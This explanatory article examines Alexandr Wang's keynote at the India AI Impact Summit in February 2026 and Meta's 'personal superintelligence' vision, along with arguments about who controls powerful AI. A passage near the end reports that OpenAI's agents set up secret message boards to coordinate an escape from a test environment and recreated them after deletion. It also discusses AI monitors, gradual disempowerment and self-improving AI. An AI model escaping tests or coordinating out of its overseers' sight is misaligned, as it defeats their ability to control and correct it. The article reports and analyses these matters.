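# Alexandr Wang's "personal superintelligence" speech at the India AI Impact Summit, February 2026

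## Who is Alexandr Wang, and why was Meta at the New Delhi summit?

On 19 February 2026, Alexandr Wang, Chief AI Officer of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, gave a keynote at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. He described "personal superintelligence", Meta's name for a very capable AI that knows one person's goals and context and works for that person, and promised new models within a couple of months. The speech lasted a little under ten minutes, going by the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Alexandr Wang* (2026), and included several promises and arguments that outsiders can now check.

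### The summit

The New Delhi meeting was the fourth in a series of AI summits held by governments. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, it was meant to bring politicians and the heads of the leading AI companies together to tackle existential risks, meaning dangers on the scale of human extinction. More than 150 officials, executives and academics came. According to the Atlantic Council (2025), the more than two dozen countries present closed the summit with a warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

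The New Delhi summit opened on 16 February and was planned for five days but ran for six. Brookings (2026) gives 600,000 recorded participants, against a little over 1,000 in Paris the year before and 100 at Bletchley. The comparison favours Delhi because its summit had a public expo attached, with robots, holograms and a simulated cricket pitch. Shaastra's *Scaling the summit* (2026) gives half a million footfalls, so anyone who came on three days was presumably counted three times. NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026) put registrations at over 250,000.

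Prime Minister Narendra Modi formally opened the summit on the 19th, the day Wang spoke. President Emmanuel Macron of France and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended. Sundar Pichai of Google's parent Alphabet, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies Meta was trying to catch, also came. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia cancelled at the last minute, and Bill Gates withdrew hours before his keynote that day. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) notes that hardly anyone came from China, where it was New Year.

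The summits' subject had changed along with their scale. At Seoul in May 2024, governments had already widened the discussion from the leading laboratories to the uses of AI across an economy. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office and led the American delegation to Delhi, said that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried to turn the discussion "from safety to opportunity" in Paris in February 2025 (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). India then chose the word "impact" for its own summit. The think tank CEPA compared the closing declarations and found that the words "risk" and "safety" appeared throughout the Bletchley text but not in the Delhi one. One of the Delhi summit's seven working groups was still called Safe and Trusted AI, but most speakers talked about access to computing, skills and benefits. Brookings attributes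 the shift to a desire in much of the world to take part in AI, and to a fear of being kept out by cost, regulation or poorly suited systems.

India had made that fear its theme. In the official account, *Artificial Intelligence marks a transformative chapter in human history* (PMIndia, 2026), Modi said AI must become a tool of inclusion, above all for the Global South, the summit's term for the lower- and middle-income countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Oceania. He said some countries and companies develop AI confidentially, but India believes the world will benefit only if they share it, and he supported open code. *AI investments surge in India as tech leaders convene for Delhi summit* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Abhishek Singh, who heads India's AI mission, as not wanting AI to become "private infrastructure controlled by a few companies". Meta is one of the few companies that fit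 that description. The Indian government also planned to propose a "global AI commons", a shared stock of health, education and farming applications that developing countries could adopt.

India wanted independence from the big American firms but also wanted their money. Google had committed $15 billion over five years and Microsoft $17.5 billion over four, and Amazon planned to spend $35 billion by 2030. Delegates spoke constantly of "sovereign AI", which for many of them meant models that Indians train on Indian languages and data. Kratsios instead defined a sovereign country as one that owns and uses the best technology available, and Shaastra drily added that this meant technology made in America.

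### From Los Alamos to Scale AI

Wang was 29 when he spoke in Delhi. He grew up in Los Alamos, New Mexico, a town built around a government laboratory, where his parents were physicists. His mother studies how plasma behaves inside stars. He told the audience that growing up there left him believing that anything is possible and that science should serve society. He worked at Addepar, a financial technology firm, and at the question-and-answer site Quora, according to Observer's *Meta's Controversial A.I. Chief Alexandr Wang Outlines His Superintelligence Playbook* (2026), and he studied AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2016, at 19, he founded Scale AI with Lucy Guo and dropped out. The startup incubator Y Combinator, which Sam Altman then ran, was an early backer.

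Scale sold data labelling to people building AI. Many AI systems learn from examples, and data labellers mark what the system should find in each one. For self-driving cars, Scale's workers drew boxes around the pedestrians and dogs in street photographs so that the software could better predict what was in front of the car (O'Brien, 2025, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*). General Motors and Toyota were customers.

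ChatGPT gave Scale a bigger market. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama all run on large language models. To make one, a developer has a computer program guess the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of guesses, the developer slightly adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that store what the program has learned. A model at this stage can continue any text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on answers that people have written or ranked. Scale supplied people for this training and for testing the results, and claimed to serve "every leading large language model".

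The company also won contracts to supply AI tools to the Pentagon. Kratsios, who led the American delegation in Delhi, worked for Wang as an executive at the company between Donald Trump's two terms. At 24 Wang was the world's youngest self-made billionaire, according to *Meta Befriends Scale AI*. The moderator in Delhi exaggerated this to "the youngest billionaire in history".

### Llama 4 and the rebuilding of Meta's AI work

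Meta turned to Wang because its own models had disappointed. It had released its main line, Llama, with open weights, so anyone could download the trained model, run it on their own machines and adapt it. A closed model stays on its maker's computers, and people can use it only through the maker's service. The difference matters to a country with India's aims because a developer in Bengaluru can adapt downloaded weights to Kannada and keep using them whatever the maker later decides. The maker can also do little to see or stop what people do with them.

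Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and announced that one version, Maverick, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of tests. The announcement, which Willison reproduces, also cited a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. An "experimental" version had earned that score. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and complained that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to please human voters. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental version's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The ordinary version ranked below GPT-4o and several other models when LMArena tested it, and most of those models had been out for some time, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

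Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, was blunter. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he later told the *Financial Times* the results were "fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different tests. He said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". LeCun was not a neutral source, since he had had almost nothing to do with the language models after the first Llama and was leaving to start a company with a rival approach. But LMArena's complaint supports his account of the one test where outsiders could examine the evidence. The episode matters here because Wang offered Meta's published test results in Delhi as a reason to trust the company.

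Meta had also previewed a larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, but had not released it by June. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers and engineers had been leaving Meta for a year, among them Boris Cherny, who went to Anthropic and created its programming tool Claude Code.

Shortly after the Llama 4 release, Zuckerberg messaged Wang to ask for a call. They talked for about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. His first principle was that a small number of very good people matters more than a large staff. He also called for a willingness to start from scratch. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) takes this account from a podcast the two men recorded together in October 2026. They were celebrating a new model at the time, so they probably polished the story somewhat.

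In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale for 49% of the company, and Wang moved to Meta but kept his seat on Scale's board. The stake carries no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), and only a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees were expected to go with him. O'Brien compared the deal with Microsoft's hiring of the chief executive and key staff of the startup Inflection, in which a large company also got a small one's people without formally acquiring it. The deal left Scale's customers relying on a supplier that a competitor nearly half owned, and Google and OpenAI soon said that they would look for other labellers.

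On 30 June Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Wang as the company's first Chief AI Officer. Nat Friedman, formerly chief executive of the software platform GitHub, joined him to lead products and applied research. The new division combined Meta's existing AI research and product teams with a new lab for the next generation of models. In a memo obtained by Goldman (2025, *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*), Zuckerberg named eleven researchers whom Meta had hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of the offers were rumoured to be worth $100 million.

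Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field, though the term has no agreed formal definition. Zuckerberg's memo had already promised "personal superintelligence for everyone", and he set out the idea in a public letter the next month. To do what Meta has in mind, such an AI has to be an agent. A chatbot stops after answering a question, but an agent works towards a goal. The language model inside it picks a step, such as opening a web page or drafting an email, reads the result and picks another, until it finishes the job or gets stuck. An agent therefore needs access to its user's accounts, and its mistakes can do more harm than a chatbot's wrong answer.

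The rebuilding did not go smoothly. Wang led a further reorganisation in August, and within months of the division's founding a wave of new and long-serving employees had resigned. LeCun left in November. He called Wang "young" and "inexperienced" and said he had no feel for how research works, but granted that he learns fast and knows what he does not know. Goldman had raised a similar doubt when Wang was appointed, noting that he is not a computer scientist and that many of Meta's scientists might not want to work under someone who isn't. LeCun also objected that Meta's new recruits were "completely LLM-pilled". He thinks large language models are a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence, and prefers systems that learn how the physical world behaves from video and spatial data.

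### What Meta had at stake

By February 2026 Meta had fallen behind Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Zuckerberg was promising investors a "major AI acceleration" that year, as Fortune (2026) reported. In its annual results, Meta (2026) forecast capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. Even the low end of that range would use almost as much cash as Meta's entire operations generated in 2025, which was $115.8 billion. By October the forecast had risen to between $135 billion and $145 billion, according to Gerut (2026) in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, and the company was spending more cash than it took in.

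Wang recalled on the podcast that at the end of 2025 Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, had repeatedly taken him aside to tell him that it would be "very, very bad in financial terms" if the new models failed. Advertising brought in $196 billion of Meta's $201 billion revenue in 2025. Analysts told Fortune (2025) that investors cared about superintelligence mainly as a means to better products, more engagement (how much people use a product, in minutes, visits or messages) and therefore more ads.

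India matters to this business because more than half a billion people there use Meta's apps each day, according to Wang, who gave no source for the figure. If he is right, that is more than a third of the country's 1.4 billion people and about one in seven of the 3.58 billion daily users Meta reported worldwide for December 2025. Meta's rivals were also competing for Indian users. Altman wrote that week that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India, more than anywhere except the United States, and Anthropic announced that the country had become the second-largest market for its Claude models. By Wang's figure, Meta's apps had at least five times as many Indian users in a day as ChatGPT had in a week. He had come to Delhi to describe the kind of AI Meta planned to offer them.

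## What did Wang say in the speech?

Wang spoke 1,587 words in 574 seconds, according to Digital Watch, which used software to transcribe a recording. The transcript has errors. Wang seems to call himself the chief AI officer of MIT, and a sentence about brain tumours breaks off into nonsense. The site warns that this is not an official record. The software's analysis of the session is even less reliable, since it lists a "clear consensus" on partnership between government and industry, though Wang was the only speaker. Both garbled passages make sense in the Singju Post's tidier *Alexandr Wang's Remarks @ AI Impact Summit (Transcript)* (2026). In both versions Wang mentions the Indian government's "AI Coach platform", which is probably AIKosh, the government's collection of datasets for people building AI. The errors don't affect the announcement of new models, where the two transcripts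 and the quotations in the Indian press agree word for word.

### Los Alamos, Meta and India

Wang began with "Namaste" and his childhood in Los Alamos, where his family talked about physics over dinner and another child made balls of plasma in a garage for a science fair. He said the town's scientists had worked on supercomputing, vaccines and space exploration, among other things, but he didn't mention the atomic bomb, which the laboratory there was founded to build. The bomb had come up the day before, when Wang shared a stage with Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister at the time of the Bletchley summit. Sunak said that the large AI companies would spend 20 times more on AI in 2026 than the United States had spent on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, according to Business Today's *Enormous optimism in India vs anxiety in Western countries* (2026).

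Wang based his case for Meta on the two beliefs he had brought from Los Alamos, that anything is possible and that science should serve society. He argued that Meta fits the first because it is one of the few companies with the resources, talent and ambition to advance AI at scale, and the second because it can bring the technology to the billions of people who use its apps.

Wang's first examples from India involved Meta's own products. Creators were using its AI to translate Reels, Meta's short videos, into the viewer's language. Small businesses were making ads with its tools and talking to customers through WhatsApp agents they had set up in ten minutes on a phone.

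Wang then described work by Indian developers. He said that more than 20 million disabled people in India are shut out of education, jobs and digital services, and that the organisation iSTEM had built a voice-operated system to help them study, find careers and complete tasks online. It can, for instance, convert textbooks into formats they can use. He did not say what part Meta's technology plays in it. Researchers at Ashoka University had used SAM3, a Meta model that picks out objects in images, to build OncoSeg, which outlines tumours and the organs at risk around them. Wang said it can do in seconds what takes doctors hours by hand. AgriPoint had used the same technology on leaves so farmers could check the health of their crops.

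Wang spent the most time on language. Meta had recently released its Omnilingual models, which recognise speech in more than 1,600 languages and can adapt to a new one from a few audio samples. Wang said it was "not a fantasy" that in a few years people would have real-time voice translation for every spoken language on Earth. He imagined it built into a pair of glasses, his only mention of a wearable device in the speech. He also said Meta was providing datasets in ten major Indian languages through the government's platform, so that others could build models that understand those languages and their context.

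Wang used these examples to argue that Meta did not have to be vague about its plans. He said the audience must be used to technology executives making "grand but vague assertions", but people were already using Meta's AI, and this "gives us confidence about what we're building towards". The examples support that confidence rather weakly. A model that outlines tumours or recognises speech does one job for whoever runs it, and it doesn't need information about anyone's goals. The WhatsApp agents are closer to a personal AI because they deal with people on someone's behalf, but they act for a shop rather than an individual.

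### New models "in the next couple of months"

Wang spent five sentences announcing Meta's new models. He said Meta would release them during 2026, with the first coming "in the next couple of months", and that they would be "deeply integrated with our products". He said the first ones "will be good" and that he thought Meta would be "pushing the frontier" as the year went on.

Read literally, the first phrase set a deadline of about the third week of April for Meta. Anyone can check the second by seeing whether a model runs inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, although "deeply" leaves some room for argument. The frontier is the level of any company's best models, so to push it Meta would have to get ahead of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in some respect that matters. Wang said "I think" before the claim about the frontier, which makes it more a forecast than a promise.

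Wang's word "good" is too vague to test, but it is an interesting choice after Meta's boasts about Llama 4. He did not name any rival, benchmark or model in Delhi.

He also didn't say whether Meta would let people download the new models, a large omission at a summit that focused so much on open code and sovereign AI. According to The Singju Post's introduction, Wang emphasised the importance of "open-source technology", but he described only the Omnilingual speech models as open-sourced. He mentioned openness one other time, when he closed by wishing for "a spirit of openness and collaboration" between governments and companies, which doesn't commit Meta to releasing its weights.

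### A health plan, an event and a fishing trip

Wang did not bring up personal superintelligence until about halfway through the speech. He described it as "AI that knows you, your goals, your interests" and helps with whatever the user is doing. He said people lead busy lives and would do more if they had "the time and headspace".

Wang gave a few examples of how personal superintelligence could help people. Someone who wants to be healthier could get help sticking to a plan for diet, exercise, sleep and daily routine. Someone organising an event could have the AI track progress, contact venues, arrange invitations and point out things they had not considered. It could free up time for people who love fishing or painting, or who want to travel more, and give them advice when they needed it. It could also help a user "show up as a better friend". Wang summed up the AI as something that would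 do more than a person's admin and be "an extension of you so you can be you more".

These examples require different capabilities. To contact venues and send invitations, an agent would have to deal with strangers on the user's behalf. The health plan requires much less action but a lot of private information, kept over months. Fishing advice requires no action or private information, and any chatbot could already give it in February 2026. Wang did not distinguish between these examples, so a listener could not tell how much of the vision Meta had already built.

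Wang acknowledged "how intimately your personal AI will know you" but did not explain how the AI would learn this, where Meta would keep the information or whether advertisers would benefit from it. He gave no date or price. He also did not describe how the AI would be superintelligent, and a capable human assistant could do everything on his list.

Wang then raised and answered two objections. The first was that companies like Meta want to get people hooked and leave them "passively staring at screens". He replied that personal superintelligence was meant to do the opposite. Observer took this as an apparent reference to a trial in Los Angeles, where Meta was defending itself that month against claims that its practices had fuelled social media addiction and harmed young people. The second was that Meta would not do the work responsibly. "Take us at our incentives", he answered, arguing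 that people would not use a personal AI they couldn't trust and that Meta would lose them to competitors.

To support this, Wang listed what Meta already does. It publishes model cards, which are documents describing a model's intended use and test results. Before a release, it assesses the risks, has people attack the model to find its faults (red teaming), and trains the model further to reduce the risks. After the release, it monitors broad trends in how people use AI in its apps. Wang said the company was also working on new tests for risks "we haven't yet confronted" and on using AI itself to strengthen the checks. The closest he came to a new commitment on openness about safety was a vague statement that Meta was "looking at ways to share even more" as its models advance.

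### The appeal to governments

Wang ended the speech with policy. He said AI has four building blocks: talent, energy, data and compute (the processing power needed to train and run models). He said governments and industry should work together to secure access to each, so that countries could, in his words, "build for your needs, not ours", but he did not say who should pay for what.

He asked governments for "bold national AI strategies" and for policies that encourage innovation, in place of "patchworks of inconsistent regulations". He didn't name any law or country. People Matters' *Locally designed AI key to inclusive growth, says Meta AI chief* quotes him more bluntly as saying "We need policies that encourage innovation", but the words "We need" are not in the transcript.

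Wang then said that he did not want AI to be "one-size-fits-all". He wanted it to serve his listeners' needs and be "designed for the challenges and opportunities that are unique to India", to the Global South and to the rest of the world. He said this would be possible only if the public and private sectors were "on the same side". He ended by repeating that anything is possible and asking the audience to work with Meta.

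### Headlines about tailored models

Several Indian outlets linked this wish to the announcement of new models. According to The Morung Express' *New AI models tailored to address local needs in India, Global South* (2026), a story from the news agency IANS, Wang added that the new models "will serve local needs in India and across Global South". People Matters reported that they would come "with a strong focus on serving local needs". The Mainstream's *Meta highlights India as key market to accelerate personal superintelligence vision* (2026) went further, reporting that Meta had designed the models "specifically for different markets".

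The Morung Express headline misreports what Wang announced. He expressed the wish about 650 words, or four minutes, after the announcement, and in between he covered the personal AI, the two objections, Meta's safety work and regulation. The wish was about "these amazing technologies" in general. He attached no product or date to it, and he made it depend on cooperation from governments. The newspaper prints the two passages as separate quotations, so a careful reader could have noticed that the headline did not follow from them.

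Other reports followed the speech more closely. New Kerala's *Meta AI Tools Transform Indian Creators & Businesses, Says Chief AI Officer* described the new models as intended for deeper product integration, and Observer mentioned a batch of models in the coming months without linking them to any country. Business Today's (2026) report of the keynote focused on personal superintelligence and left out the new models.

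In the speech, Meta promised everyone some new models by about April. For India in particular, it offered data in ten languages that other people could use to build their own models. According to the headlines, Meta had promised models made for Indian conditions, so anyone later judging whether Meta kept its promises would reach different conclusions depending on which version they used.

### Wang's other appearances in Delhi

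In the keynote, Wang presented India mainly as a large market and a source of examples. The Financial Express headline *Meta makes AI personal, and India central* (2026) fits his other remarks that week better.

Wang spoke with Sunak on 18 February at Bharat Mandapam, according to The Tribune (2026). Asianet Newsable (2026) gives the event's title as "Governing in the Age of AI: Sovereignty, Impact and Strategy". Wang called India "a very positive case study", largely because of its talent. He said he had been at a dinner with Indian founders and investors the night before, where he heard that India has more consumer AI startups than the United States.

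He was also much more dramatic about the technology than he would be in the keynote. According to Business Today's report of the conversation, he divided recent AI development into three periods. From 2018 to 2024, developers improved their models mainly by spending more computing power on pre-training, the text-prediction stage, and the gains were predictable. The second period began towards the end of 2024 with reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts at a task, and models began to reason. At the end of 2025, Wang said, the industry entered "the era of recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems increasingly contribute to building their successors. He spoke of "dramatic speed-ups" inside the company and called 2026 "an inflexion point". In the keynote the next day, he talked about fishing and event planning instead and did not mention AI that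 helps to build better AI.

On the afternoon of the keynote, Wang also joined a round table with Modi and about 28 chief executives and other industry leaders. Digital Watch lists both sessions as starting at 2 p.m., so he presumably went from one to the other. According to Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* (2026), he thanked Modi for visiting Meta's booth to see its Ray-Ban glasses and Be My Eyes, a service for blind and partially sighted people. He promised AI tools for the tens of millions of small businesses that use WhatsApp and Facebook in India. He also talked about delivering government services through WhatsApp, as the state of Andhra Pradesh was already doing, and said he thought people had bought more than 100 million subway tickets through the app the year before. He did not mention personal superintelligence to Modi.

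The Mainstream quotes Wang's strongest statement about India, that it is "one of the most important countries for Meta, full stop", and one of the few where "we could scale personal superintelligence very fast". The article says only that he spoke "at the summit" and mixes the quotation with lines from the keynote, but the words are not in the keynote transcript or in his contribution to the round table. He said them either on some other occasion or in a part of the Sunak conversation that Business Today and Asianet Newsable did not report. In The Mainstream's version they come just before his comparison of Indian and American startups, which suggests the Sunak event, though he could have repeated the comparison in an interview. The Mainstream has him stating the comparison as a fact, without mentioning the dinner.

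## What does "personal superintelligence" mean, and would it leave people in control?

In Delhi, Wang explained personal superintelligence using the examples of diets, events and fishing trips. Zuckerberg had been using the phrase for almost eight months, partly to answer the political question of who should direct an AI that is more capable than any person. He thinks each person should direct their own.

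### From a memo to a manifesto

The phrase "personal superintelligence" reached the public through Zuckerberg's 30 June 2025 memo setting up Meta Superintelligence Labs. He wrote that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and would begin "a new era for humanity" (Fortune, 2025). Gizmodo's *Mark Zuckerberg Already Knows Your Life* argued that Zuckerberg wanted to "build the AI that leads you", since an assistant that anticipates its owner's needs may end up making the owner's decisions.

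Zuckerberg explained what he meant a month later in a roughly 600-word letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that the AI would help people reach their goals, create things, have adventures and "be a better friend". It would know its owner deeply, partly through glasses that pick up what the wearer sees and hears. He contrasted this with the plans of unnamed "others in the industry" who, he said, want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would "live on a dole of its output".

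In Delhi, Wang repeated Mark Zuckerberg's claim that personal superintelligence would help people be better friends. He left out Zuckerberg's criticism of rivals who, Zuckerberg said, want to automate all valuable work and have humanity live on a dole. Wang came closest to that political argument when he told governments that they should be able to build for their own needs and not Meta's.

Zuckerberg returned to the argument in a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece on 28 July 2026, covered by Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). On 10 August he published a much longer version, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. It adds promises of an agent that works around the clock, a free version for billions of people, an auction for those who want to buy more computing power, and a "fully private mode" in which even Meta could not see the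 user's information.

It also changes what Meta means by safety. In 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta must be rigorous about reducing the risks and careful about which models it opened to everyone. In 2026 he called a balance of power "the foundation of safety", which made giving everyone superintelligence the main protection against its dangers. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that centralisation worried him more than any specific risk others were discussing.

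### How much of it needs superintelligence?

The usual definition of superintelligence goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in the late 1990s defined it as beating the best human brains in fields including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. That definition covers only ability. Meta's phrase adds that the AI knows one person well and works for that person, and most of Meta's examples depend on those additions rather than on superhuman ability.

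In the August essay, Zuckerberg says his own agent monitors his sleep, gives him feedback while he trains, plans recipes for him and his daughter to bake at weekends, and orders the ingredients. A trainer, a cook and a secretary could do all of this, and rich people already employ all three. An AI would make such help cheap and available at any hour. That would be a large change for most people, but it doesn't require the AI to outthink anyone. The promised tutor with "a PhD in every subject" would know more than any single teacher, though a human expert in the relevant subject could still give each lesson.

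Other items in the essay do need superhuman ability. Zuckerberg expects people to use AI to discover a drug for a relative's disease, and he imagines AI lawyers and computer security experts better than any human. He also predicts that small numbers of people will run companies "at significant scale" with the help of their agents, though that may not require superhuman ability.

The owner of a personal AI can easily check its work on ordinary tasks, by tasting the cake or ringing the venue. To check a new drug, they would need trials, other experts, or another AI, because they couldn't judge it by looking at the formula. The owner is therefore least able to supervise the uses that would justify the word "superintelligence".

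When the letter appeared, *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI 'superintelligence'* (Goldman, 2025) called the mission "strangely small" for a company spending tens of billions of dollars a year on it. Altman talked about rebuilding society and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind talked about the secrets of the universe, while Zuckerberg offered smart glasses and friendship. Goldman asked whether Meta shouldn't at least mention curing cancer. The August essay does mention it, but its main example of medical research is Biohub, the organisation Zuckerberg runs with his wife, Priscilla Chan, rather than anything Meta sells. Goldman's criticism of the letter was fair, and it also applies to Wang's speech. A competent assistant for billions of people could be worth the money, but neither Zuckerberg nor Wang explained why it would have to be superintelligent.

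### Meta's argument for personal control

Between them, the letter and the essay contain an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence is coming within a few years, so the main question is who will direct it.
2. People's values conflict, so no single superintelligence could be good for everyone.
3. If a few institutions direct it, they will automate people's work, and everyone else will depend on what those institutions hand out.
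4. If each person directs their own, people keep their agency, and their AIs check one another.

Zuckerberg concludes that the safest course is to deliver superintelligence to everyone.

The forecast has become easier to believe since he made it. In November 2026 a mathematician announced that he had used a large language model, the kind of system Yann LeCun calls a dead end, to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. But progress in medicine or engineering also needs experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter. Wang describes superintelligence as "coming", but Meta is spending more than $100 billion a year to help bring it about, and his argument doesn't address whether to build it at all.

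Zuckerberg is right that people's values conflict, but this does not show that everybody needs an AI of their own. Courts and electricity grid operators serve people who agree on very little, because rules limit what these institutions may decide. Conflicting values are likewise a reason to limit the authority of any central AI.

At least some people do hold the view Wang opposes. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes meeting an employee of a large AI lab who expected AI to rule over people permanently and hoped it would be benevolent. He did not want this, but he preferred it to everyone dying, which he feared more. Teslo found this attitude common in San Francisco, though she had been there for only three weeks and her evidence comes from conversations.

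### Would people avoid the dole?

The dole described in Zuckerberg's letter would result from automation. If an AI can do someone's job better and for less money, the employer has a reason to use it whether two companies or two billion people control such systems. A worker who lost their job would still have a personal AI, but so would everyone else, and it would earn them money only if it helped them sell something that other people's AIs could not supply.

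Zuckerberg's answer is that computing power will always be limited, so it would be wasteful to use it to automate existing jobs if people can use it to invent very valuable things. He adds that 90% of people were once farmers and that workers have always found new things to do. A shortage of computing power would indeed leave some work for humans even if AI were better at everything, but that work might not pay well. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, whose writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, points out that businesses don't choose between invention and automation, since the two go together.

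The planned auction is also a problem for the argument. Zuckerberg argues that a superintelligent lawyer would be unfair if only one person had one, but would make justice fairer than it is now if everyone did. But if people can buy more computing power, a large company in a dispute with a tenant on the free version could put far more of it into the case, so the company's superintelligent lawyer would be better than the tenant's. Zuckerberg expects the auction to direct capacity to "whatever people collectively find most valuable", but auctions measure what people are willing to pay, so rich people's preferences would count for more.

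### Can people supervise something cleverer than they are?

People already do this in a limited way. A patient can't judge a surgeon's technique, but the patient decides whether to have the operation, can ask another surgeon, and relies on a system that licenses surgeons and lets patients sue them. Some difficult work is also easy to check. For example, a computer can verify a formal mathematical proof line by line, no matter what wrote it.

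Zuckerberg makes a different argument, based on alignment, which usually means getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend it to have. He complains that most labs use alignment to enforce a central set of values, citing a leading model that refused to help with a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. Meta would instead align each agent with its user's goals, within legal and safety limits. He argues that people will not give sensitive tasks to agents they don't trust, so if billions of people come to use and scrutinise personal agents, Meta "will have solved alignment to individuals' interests".

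That conclusion doesn't follow, because wide use would show that people trust their agents, not that the agents deserve it. Users would notice a missed booking or a bad recipe, but they would be much less likely to notice advice that was slightly worse than it could have been, or anything an agent did out of sight. Platformer gives an example from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents set up secret message boards to coordinate an escape from a test environment, and set them up again after the company deleted them. Unlike individual users, OpenAI employs people to watch for this kind of behavior.

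Zuckerberg also expects AIs to check other AIs, especially if several labs build models with different values. This idea is more promising, and people outside Meta hold versions of it. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to use AI monitors to keep humans in charge and to keep well-behaved systems ahead of badly behaved ones. Barak still expects people to lose control on the present path. The checks would also need to be independent. A billion agents running the same Muse model would share its faults, so asking a second one would add little as a check.

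### One company and billions of agents

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, agreed with Zuckerberg's goal but disputed how Meta would reach it. According to Shimabukuro (2026), who wrote his summary with the help of an AI, Goertzel distinguishes a balance of power among a system's users from a balance of power over the system. If every personal superintelligence runs on Meta's computers under Meta's licences, there is only a balance among users. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* makes the same objection: "But access is not power." Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, adds that Meta is one of five companies that own two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI.

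If Meta changed the model behind its agents, it could alter the advice that all their users received at once. No user would have agreed to the change, and many would not know about it. An agent's memory of its owner would also make it harder to leave Meta, because a competitor's agent would lack that memory unless Meta let the owner take it along.

Meta's partial answers include a fully private mode, which would stop the company from reading the information an agent has. That would be a real improvement on its Meta AI assistant. Axios noted in August that Meta's policies allowed it to train on nearly everything people told that assistant, although the company had recently added an incognito mode. Even with a fully private agent, Meta could still change how the agent behaves or what it costs.

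Open weights would do more, because people could also store the agent's memory at home. Meta said in August that it would resume releasing some open-weight models. But a model small enough for a home computer will usually be weaker than one in a data centre, and most people will not want to run their own. Zuckerberg also gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases, because he did not think anyone should decide alone. In the same passage, he acknowledged that Meta is "a founder-controlled company".

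### Could people hand over control little by little?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could also lose control without any AI deceiving them or seizing power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI becomes a cheaper substitute, those institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. People could try to correct this by voting or by spending their money differently, but both forms of influence would weaken too, since people with less income have less to spend and companies can use their wealth to shape politics.

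Competition would speed up the process. Suppose two shopkeepers use AI agents to deal with customers. One reads every message before it goes out, and the other lets the agent answer at once, agree discounts and order stock. If the agent is good, the second shopkeeper wins customers, and the first has to stop checking or lose the business. Each decision to delegate is sensible, and both shopkeepers remain formally in charge. But after some years neither could explain why their shop stocks what it does, and they would have to close for a month to take back control.

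One reply to Kulveit and colleagues supports Meta's case for personal superintelligence. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that most of the problem would go away if everyone had an AI representative that was truly aligned with them, could compete with other AIs, and arrived before people had lost their power. It could warn its owner about where things were heading and help to organise a response. This is probably the best argument anyone has made for Meta's plan, but its conditions are hard to meet. An agent on a free plan may not be able to compete with a corporation's, and nobody yet knows how to verify that an agent is aligned with its owner. A warning also would not help the shopkeeper much unless the competitor down the road agreed to slow down too.

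Zuckerberg describes the same competitive pressure among AI companies. In Meta's essay, he writes that once AI can improve itself, any lab that doesn't let its system direct substantial computing power towards improving itself "will inherently fall behind". He calls this a dilemma and proposes that Meta, other labs and cloud companies build enough capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while committing "the significant majority" of it to people's own goals.

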